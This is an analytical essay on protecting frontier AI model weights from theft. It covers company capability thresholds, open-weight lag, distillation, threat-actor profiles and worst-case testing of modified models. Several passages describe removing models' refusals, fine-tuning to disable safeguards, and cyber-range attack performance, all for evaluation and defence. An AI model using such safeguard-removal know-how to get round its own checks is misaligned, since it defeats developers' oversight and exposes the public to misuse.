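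Google DeepMind's framework is more flexible still. Its second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced recommended security levels for its capability thresholds, and the current version, from April 2026, includes a stricter "Security Level 2+". But Google DeepMind can accept a lower level than recommended if its security matches what others apply to similar models. It can also publish the weights of a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

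Both companies have a sound reason for their conditions, since guarding one set of weights achieves less if thieves can easily take another just as good. But if every developer may simply match the others, all of them could stay at a low level of protection even though each would prefer a higher one. Anthropic itself warns that the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace.

### The levels declared so far

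OpenAI's Critical threshold is the highest that any of the three has publicly said one of its models has reached. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but on 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra OpenAI's first Critical model. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. By late October, OpenAI had a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

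The framework was not ready for this, although in April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical. OpenAI had also promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable protections. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version when Terra came out.

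OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A thief can't use an encrypted checkpoint without the key, but encrypting checkpoints doesn't protect the weights in a chip's memory while the model is running. The SL5 draft proposes to close that gap with better chips. OpenAI hasn't given a RAND level for Astra's defences, so outsiders can't easily tell which thieves they would stop.

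Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2. Under Anthropic's table, the model calls for ASL-3 and precautions against opportunistic theft. The declarations for Opus 5.5 and Astra concern different abilities, so they do not show that Opus 5.5 is less dangerous. Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking ability equal to Astra's would put a model at the top of OpenAI's scale but would not by itself cross any of Anthropic's thresholds.

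### A fivefold speed-up of AI research

Barnett and Scher suggest two overlapping capability levels, a fivefold boost to AI research and OpenAI's Critical level. For AI research, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if progress runs at five times its 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI's example of that pace is going from its o1 model to o3, a full generation, in four weeks.

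Anthropic sets its threshold at double the usual rate of progress. It gives an example in which, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" computing grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 9² = 81 times. By the same method, OpenAI's fivefold rate would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. OpenAI's threshold therefore requires far more than two and a half times as much growth as Anthropic's, although the companies measure from different starting points.

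"A fivefold boost" could also refer to researchers' output instead of the field's progress. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, since computing power and other inputs may stay the same. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, five times the research labour with the same computing power would produce about 2.2 (√5) times the progress. That is just above Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. Anyone who adopted Barnett and Scher's suggestion would have to specify which meaning they intended.

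These definitions also measure what the model does for its developer, not what it would do for a thief. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its definition so that the threshold isn't crossed when AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. It reasoned that the trend might simply continue. That is sensible for detecting runaway progress, but a rival with weaker models, plenty of chips and none of the same obstacles might advance much faster with a stolen copy. Anthropic's alternative test, whether its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, measures the model's own abilities more directly.

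The other suggested threshold, a Critical rating, is easier to apply because OpenAI has already declared two models Critical in cyber. If Barnett and Scher meant Critical in any category, a model whose weights must not spread has existed since at least September 2026. OpenAI has announced no model that qualifies if they meant Critical in AI research only.

### Training compute and perplexity

A government might prefer a threshold that doesn't depend on a company's judgement, such as the amount of computation used in training. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule covering the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except models whose weights anyone could download. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule.

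Training compute has real advantages. A developer knows it before a model is finished, inspectors can check it against chips and electricity, and a model can't hide it by performing badly on a test. For a language model, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Mistral Large 4 has over a trillion parameters in total, but only 52 billion are active, so 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train it on about 320 trillion tokens. If Mistral had used 30 trillion, initial training would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the limit.

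Training compute is only weakly connected to danger, and the connection gets weaker over time. A fixed compute limit would miss capability gains that don't require more training compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, developers could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later. Distillation can also put much of a large model's ability into one trained with far less computation, and by Ord's rule of thumb, someone who holds a model's weights can make up for less training by using more computation at inference.

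The exemption for published weights was an even worse measure of danger, because it would have freed a file from export controls once anyone in the world could have it. The exemption makes practical sense as a way to limit the controls to files a government can still guard, since officials can't control the export of something people everywhere can already download. But the export controls couldn't have marked the point at which control of the weights is lost, because they stopped applying at that point.

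OpenAI has since proposed a measure taken from the model itself. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company called for industry-wide limits on capability, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually come next, then:

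perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which usually goes with greater general ability. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which training compute does not measure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories. One likely reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently, so two models that predict a passage equally well can have very different perplexities. For example, if one model divides a passage into 250 tokens and another into 200, and both give the whole passage the same probability, a perplexity of 8 for the first corresponds to 8^(250/200), or about 13.5, for the second. Regulators could correct for this by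 measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts.

A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki also concedes. Someone with a copy of a model and a large budget could therefore get far more from it than its perplexity suggests. OpenAI published scores for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

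Neither number measures a specific danger. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in biology capability if one developer had filtered its training data. OpenAI proposes using perplexity only alongside other evaluations, and wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models do. A developer could meet that condition and still protect its weights poorly against theft.

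### How close these levels come to the two thresholds

A harm threshold needs to specify who holds the model, how long they have, what countermeasures they face and how much harm they could do. Anthropic's CB-2 comes closest to including all four. It covers a well-funded team with recent PhDs, and weapons that could do damage comparable to Covid-19 or worse. It doesn't specify how long the team has or which countermeasures it faces, but an evaluator could add those without changing the definition much.

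OpenAI's High threshold for biology also specifies the user, a novice. It involves much less harm than Anthropic's threshold, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Covid-19, by comparison, killed millions. A copy of a model could therefore allow severe harm by OpenAI's definition that is a thousand times smaller than a catastrophe by Anthropic's.

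The Critical rating for cyber is less specific. It is defined by the kinds of systems the model can break into, and leaves out who is using it, how many systems they attack and what happens next. Breaking into a hospital network and shutting down a country's power supply might require the same skill at finding flaws, but the shutdown would also require the holder to know a good deal about power grids and the operators to fail to restore service quickly. A copy of a model rated Critical could therefore put some holders past the harm threshold, but the rating alone doesn't establish that.

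Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by identifying the main routes to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need for them. A model below the level shouldn't be able to contribute much to the harm, but one above it might still be unable to cause it, because whoever holds the model could lack money, materials or skill. The level is therefore useful as an early warning for a developer deciding when to strengthen its defences, but it shouldn't be treated as the harm threshold.

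Developers have good reasons to act well before models reach the harm threshold. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on buildings, chips and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead. If a developer started building an SL5 site only once theft would be catastrophic, it would be unable to protect its weights adequately for several years. The capability level at which it is prudent to start work depends on how dangerous the model is now, how fast models improve and how long construction takes.

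None of the company levels defines the restraint threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for biology comes closest, since one reason for it is that a new pathogen could spread while society had few safeguards available. But that reason concerns whether anyone could contain the disease, not whether the police could stop the holder before an outbreak. Barnett and Scher's two capability levels don't define the threshold either, because neither establishes whether the world could still halt AI development.

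The weights of Terra and Astra could differ greatly in how hard they are to restrain, even though both models are rated Critical in cyber. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matches Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, and the price may not reflect the cost of running them. If it does, and Terra needs far fewer chips, a stolen copy of Terra would be much easier to hide from a government that was monitoring large clusters.

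## How much a copy adds to what its holder already has

Terra's weights would be worth much less to a thief if anyone could download an equally good model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the extent to which a published model increases the risk of misuse beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. The idea applies equally well to stolen copies. If w₀ is the best substitute the holder already has, then in the notation used earlier:

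marginal harm = H(w, h, t, m) − H(w₀, h, t, m)

An absolute threshold depends only on what someone can do with the model, while a relative one depends on how much the model adds to what its holder could already do. A model that can find serious flaws in widely used software might cross an absolute threshold whoever has it. It crosses a relative one only if the holder couldn't already find such flaws some other way.

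The best substitute for a stolen copy depends on who holds it. A state may have its own model or a staff of experts, whereas a criminal group may have to choose between an open-weight model and an account with a provider. A stolen copy is free of the controls the provider places on an account, but it is no more capable than the same model used through that account. An open-weight model has no such controls, so the copy's only advantage over it is greater ability.

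### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the best of them is the usual baseline. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of ability, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores are approximate. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, runs from about 148 to 159, which includes its central estimate of 158 for GPT-5.5.

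In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a separate estimate for cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

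AISI cautions against inferring the lag in other capabilities from these results. A threshold for help with biological weapons would need its own comparison, particularly if developers of open-weight models filter their training data.

The baseline moved again within weeks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

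The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the results are a fair guide to what a thief could get from a stolen copy. The tests were few and preliminary, but a thief who took one of those models in July would apparently have gained an ability that the best open-weight model lacked, a kind of difference that a lag expressed in months can hide.

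Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability was GLM-5.3, which trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. This doesn't show that the gap had widened since July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

### A thief with a four-month lead

Suppose a thief steals a newly released model on 1 January, when it is four months ahead of the best open-weight model. If open-weight developers improve as steadily as closed ones have, the thief's lead over people using open-weight models will shrink to two months by 1 March, and someone will publish an equally capable model around 1 May. The stolen copy will be as capable then as it was in January, but anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same things.

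Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024 supports a longer estimate. At that rate, open-weight developers would need almost seven months (8 ÷ 14 of a year) to close an 8-point gap, so the thief's lead would last until late July. The four-month figure is the time since closed models were only as good as today's open ones. The thief's lead depends instead on how long open models will take to match today's closed ones, which the seven-month figure estimates but nobody can know on the day of the theft. The two periods would be equal if progress were perfectly steady, but closed models seem to have gained their latest 8 points unusually fast.

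Setting up the copy takes time, which shortens the lead. A thief who needs six weeks to find hardware, remove the model's refusals and build tools around it has two and a half of the four months left. But these lags are measured from release dates, and a developer may use a model internally for some time before releasing it. Someone who stole the weights three months before release would start with a lead of seven months.

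The lead matters only for tasks that the stolen model can do and the best open-weight model can't. The theft lets the thief do those tasks sooner, by however long the lead lasts. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders lose that time against the thief, and against everyone if the thief publishes the weights.

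If a stolen model is four months ahead of open-weight models, a group could easily complete a cyberattack that takes days within that lead. In a weapons project lasting a year, the group could use a downloaded model instead for the last eight months, so the theft would add less. It would add more if the stolen model got the group past an obstacle at the beginning, or if open-weight models lag further behind in biology than they do in general.

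Leike expects that an escaped model would not stay at the frontier for long. The same applies to stolen models, since few thieves could keep improving them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. If that trend continues, models on home computers will soon match a stolen frontier model, at least on benchmarks.

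As newer models overtake a stolen one, the thief loses their advantage but can still do everything the model made possible. This should reassure a company worried about competitors more than a government worried about attacks. A model that can help design a pathogen in January can still do so a year later, when many other models may be able to as well. The danger falls only if defences have improved in the meantime.

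### When the copy speeds up research

A thief who trains models can use the copy to improve them. Take a rival developer whose own models are as good as the best open-weight ones, four months behind the model it steals. It would have reached that level in four months anyway. If the copy makes its research s times as fast, it gets there in 4/s months, so the theft saves:

time saved = 4 × (1 − 1/s) months

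A copy that speeds up a rival's research by a quarter saves it 0.8 months, one that doubles the speed saves two months, and one that makes the research five times as fast saves 3.2 months. The saving can't exceed four months, because the copy stops helping once the rival's own models are as good as the copy. From then on the rival makes the same progress it would have made without the theft, only earlier.

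A two-month saving matters more when the field is moving faster. In OpenAI's example of Critical research automation, developers complete a generation of models in four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Two months would then put the rival about two generations ahead of where it would otherwise have been, compared with less than half a generation at the 2024 pace. Theft that saves a rival the same number of months therefore becomes more dangerous as AI takes over more of the research.

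This calculation assumes a rival with enough chips to run experiments. Without them, the thief's lead simply shrinks as described above.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival with stolen weights could also train its own models on the stolen model's outputs. It could generate as much of this data as its chips allow, without needing accounts that a provider could close. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of already collecting such data from hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

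Anthropic later made a larger accusation that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million interactions through roughly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude*). That is about 640,000 interactions a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. A provider would have to link the accounts to one another to notice anything unusual.

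On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, the developer of GLM. MeriTalk reports that the agencies allege six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that they consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. When the White House made similar claims in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

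Even if the allegations are true, the number of queries is a poor measure of how much ability the companies gained. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions that a large model processes in training, though a strong model's worked answers may be unusually useful. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. This could be because a hosted model refuses many requests for working attacks, so a model trained on its answers would see few examples. Only Moonshot could confirm or rule this out.

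If that explanation is right, distillation substitutes well for stolen weights in ordinary programming but poorly in the fields that providers guard most closely. A stolen copy would therefore add the most in those fields, which are the ones safety policies address.

Stopping distillation could also make weight theft more attractive. If the open-weight models that serve as the baseline get some of their ability from distilling Claude or GPT, ending distillation would slow their progress. Their lag behind the frontier would grow, and a stolen copy would keep its advantage for longer.

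### Stealing the methods instead

Learning a developer's methods is another way to gain the same abilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a new architecture, a better way to select training data or a cheaper way to run a finished model.

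Stolen weights give their holder a working model immediately. Stolen insights don't provide a model, but they can improve every model the thief later trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human feedback. Someone who stole that technique before its publication could have made each later model more useful. A thief without the means to use an insight could still sell it to someone who has them.

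The RAND report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, four months' worth of insights would reduce the computation by 1 − 2^(−4/8), or about 29%. This would greatly benefit a developer with a large training budget but not a terrorist group that trains no models, so it is mainly states and rival companies that could use insights as a substitute for stolen weights.

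Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Participants in RAND's expert workshop pointed out that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data would block terabytes of weights but not a few sentences an employee remembers. A laboratory could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead to a well-equipped rival if its methods leaked. A thief who does get the weights may also be able to work out some of the methods from them.

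Even without theft, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability keeps falling. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years, which matches the yearly fall Ord gives. Kembery adds that frontier models might accelerate this by helping researchers find more efficient algorithms, although progress could also plateau. If the projection is roughly right, many organisations will be able to afford by the early 2030s an ability that only a few companies can afford to build today.

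### Small steps

A relative threshold adjusts to this rising baseline, which is also its main weakness. Suppose a government lets developers publish any model that scores no more than 2 points above the best open-weight one on Epoch's index. Seven successive releases, each 2 points better than the last, would all comply with the rule and together raise the best open-weight score by 14 points, which is a year of progress at the frontier. Each release might add only slightly to the risk, but nobody would have decided that the total was acceptable, and nobody could withdraw the models.

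Under a relative threshold, the least careful developer also sets the baseline for everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers have no common standard for releasing weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The second company could then use that release to justify publishing a similar model. OpenAI used a milder version of this reasoning for gpt-oss in 2025. It judged that the model might add a little to biological risk but wouldn't advance the frontier much, since another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

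Defenders of relative thresholds can reply that absolute ones forbid releases that change nothing. Once people can download Kimi K3, a ban on publishing an equally capable model protects nobody from K3 and only deprives users of an alternative, which might have better safeguards or documentation. An absolute threshold also gets more restrictive as training becomes cheaper, and could eventually apply to models a university could train from scratch.

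This reply is convincing when two models are interchangeable, but similar test scores don't guarantee that they are. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices. If those prices match the true cost of running the models, which they may not, someone with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Publishing a model no more capable than its predecessors could therefore still add to the risk.

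A regulator could also measure every release against what was available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026, instead of against the latest open-weight model. Small increases would then add up instead of being absorbed into a new baseline with each release. The regulator would have to keep testing old models with new tools, though, because people keep finding ways to improve their performance.

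### Matching the rule to the threshold

For the harm threshold, a comparison makes sense because the threshold concerns one particular holder. As defined earlier, a state that already has an equally capable model crosses it by stealing a copy, although the theft has given it no new power to cause a catastrophe. An extra condition removes that oddity:

H(w₀, h, t, m₀) < D ≤ H(w, h, t, m₀)

A copy crosses the threshold only if its holder couldn't cause a catastrophe without it but could with it. Because D stays fixed, a series of small improvements can't avoid this rule. The first model that enables the holder to cause D crosses the threshold, even if it is only slightly better than the one before. Nobody can measure H precisely enough to identify that model in advance, so an evaluator would have to leave a margin.

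The restraint threshold needs an absolute level, because governments have to contain the total of what people can do with the newest copy and everything already in circulation. If the threshold measured only what each copy adds, each small release might leave governments slightly less able to intervene, until they could no longer intervene at all. Such a relative rule would also be most lenient when open-weight models were already close to the dangerous level, because the last step would look small. Someone therefore has to set the level before any open-weight model reaches it.

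Once a public model has passed that level, guarding another model with the same ability does little to restore control. Something like this has already happened with one ability, though far below the scale of a catastrophe. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. Better security for Astra's weights wouldn't stop anyone from using GLM-5.3 this way. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

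## How to test whether a set of weights crosses the threshold

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested only the version they release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's August 2025 study of its model gpt-oss, notes that developers of earlier models estimated possible harm by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Some developers publish fuller tests, such as Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which compares that model with Meta's risk thresholds and with other models of similar ability. But anyone with a copy of a model can change it, so tests of the original may understate the danger.

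An assessment of weights therefore has to estimate the most that a holder could get out of them. For holder h with weights w, call this

E(w, h) = max score(a(w)), over every change a that h can afford

A "change" here means anything from removing refusals to adding a web browser. An ordinary pre-release test measures the score for one version of the model. E can't be lower than that score, because leaving the model alone is one of the options. Evaluators can try only some of the possible changes, so their results give a lower bound on E.

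A full assessment would have seven steps:

1. Name the holder and its money, skills, equipment and time.
2. Test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.
3. Add the further training and tools the holder could afford.
4. Measure each dangerous capability separately.
5. Plot the results against spending on inference.
6. Find the smallest hardware on which the results hold up.
7. Compare the results with those of models anyone can download.

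### Naming the holder

An evaluator can't decide how much money, time or expertise to put into the test without specifying who is assumed to hold the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies and found little consistency. The AI company Magic described a malicious computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe any attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have disclosed very little about the attackers they have in mind.

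Zhang proposes describing every holder by the same six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last two columns below are Zhang's own examples, a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone and a group of five criminals who want money quickly.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI (S) | Prompts through existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in the field | S2 | S3 |
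| Knowledge of the field (P) | None | Mastery | P3 | P2 |
| Organisation (C) | One to four people doing everything | Institution of 100 or more | C1 | C2 |
| Infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | I2, a shared university laboratory | I3 |
| Money (F) | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | F1, under $1,000 | F3, $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time (T) | Under a day | Over six months | T4, one to six months | T2, a day to a week |

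The money tiers come from the cost of real attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The evidence for the time tiers is weaker, because it combines how long terrorists planned their attacks with how long hackers stayed in a network undetected. Zhang acknowledges that these are different things.

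An attacker's profile affects how evaluators should design the test. The researcher already knows the field, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps expert participants with planning. Evaluators can also complete any steps for participants that the researcher could do unaided, so that nobody fails at something irrelevant. The criminals know less about their targets, so the test should measure whether the model can supply that knowledge within days. Zhang wants developers to record these profiles before testing, as medical researchers register trials, so that they can't choose a conveniently weak attacker after seeing the results.

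Zhang's two examples also show how hard it is to assign tiers consistently. The researcher is coded S2, which means being able to run a model on one's own machines, but is described as having used little beyond consumer interfaces (S1). The criminals are coded I3, which means owning or controlling infrastructure, but they rent theirs. The researcher's tier matters a great deal for weights, because someone at S1 couldn't run a copy without help.

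The tiers allow 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 combinations, so evaluators would have to choose a few of them. The tiers are also less useful for the holders most likely to steal frontier weights. The top money tier starts at $10 million, which puts Aum Shinrikyo in the same tier as a state spending billions. Zhang covers only weapons and cyberattacks. For a rival company that wanted to automate AI research, the most important attribute would be its supply of chips.

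### Testing a modified model

Refusals can make a test score almost meaningless. One of OpenAI's tests consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored around 20%. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than the experts.

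Evaluators should assume that a holder will have a version of the model without refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer can make such a version for testing and keep it private, as OpenAI did. Evaluators should also report refusals separately from failures, because a holder can remove refusals much more easily than fix failures.

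Removing refusals mostly reveals what the model can already do. Further training can teach it more, and tools such as a browser let it use information it never learned. How much further training and tool use a test should allow depends on who holds the weights. When Meta published the weights of its Code World Model, it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models, so it left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests. That assumption may be realistic for one amateur, but experts can download published weights too, and an amateur can then download the experts' fine-tuned versions.

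### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a much more demanding test before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using the methods OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

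That budget is well above the cap suggested earlier, which was a small fraction of the training cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $5.3 million at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. The imagined attacker could spend a large fraction of that, perhaps all of it, on modifications.

The study covered biology and cyberattacks. It left out AI research because gpt-oss was not close to OpenAI's High level in that area, and the researchers doubted that a little more training would raise it to that level.

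For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. They also gave it laboratory protocols into which another model, o3, had inserted mistakes, because finding such mistakes was the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts. The main results were:

| Test | Human score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above it |
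| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (strong individual expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median expert), 54% (higher expert benchmark) | Below both |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (strong individual expert) | Below it |

The researchers compared these results with those of a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that didn't refuse. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

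gpt-oss also generally outperformed the other open-weight models in OpenAI's tests, including Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. But the researchers hadn't given those models the same training or tools, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. When deciding whether to release a model, overestimating this is safer than underestimating it.

Cyber training achieved much less. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to retrieve hidden text. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. They also tested it on five simulated networks, where no model completed a scenario without hints.

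Removing refusals didn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks. Access to a browser didn't help either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Many failures had little to do with hacking, because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up too early. A newer model without those weaknesses might gain more from the same training, so the result is weak evidence about the open-weight models of 2026.

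The researchers list other reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training dataset was fairly small and had no examples of real zero-days, and their tools were simple. They also didn't try training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

### What the reviewers said

OpenAI's argument about the High level has two parts:

modified gpt-oss ≤ o3 (approximately), and o3 < High

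Anyone can examine the evidence for the first part, but the second depends on where the threshold for High lies. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI before the release, asked for clear criteria and didn't get them. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them.

The missing criteria matter because o3 was already close to High. It had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so METR thought this one test might largely decide a model's rating. An early version of ProtocolQA had also overstated the models' abilities, which OpenAI corrected. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

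METR's review was narrow because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

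By METR's count, OpenAI followed 8 of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the six most urgent, while OpenAI counts nine. The review clearly improved the study, which gained a new test of unpublished protocols and more training data on finding mistakes. But outsiders still have to place a good deal of trust in a company that chooses its reviewers, sets their scope and keeps its threshold private.

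METR also points out a case that the study excluded. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result. An attacker with little money or skill could then download a model that had cost far more to improve than they could afford. Anyone with published weights can therefore use other people's published changes, including those released after the assessment, while a thief who keeps a stolen model private doesn't get this help.

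### Cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one or two skills, whereas an attack on a company requires many steps in the right order. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to explore, gain access and move from machine to machine. One AISI range, for example, requires a 32-step attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version of the model did so in six of ten.

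Small improvements in reliability can make a large difference over so many steps. If all 32 were equally hard and independent, completing the attack 30% of the time would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and 60% of the time would require 98.4%. Real steps aren't equally hard, and models can often recover from a mistake, but the calculation shows why a model can fail at every full attack and then start succeeding after a modest improvement.

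It therefore helps to report how far each attempt got as well as how many succeeded. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 differed by only one completed attack in ten attempts, but by an average of six steps. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

### Uplift trials

Cyber ranges can test a model working alone, but a biological weapons project would involve people doing physical work. An uplift trial measures how much better people perform with a model than without it. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so any large difference in performance is probably due to the model.

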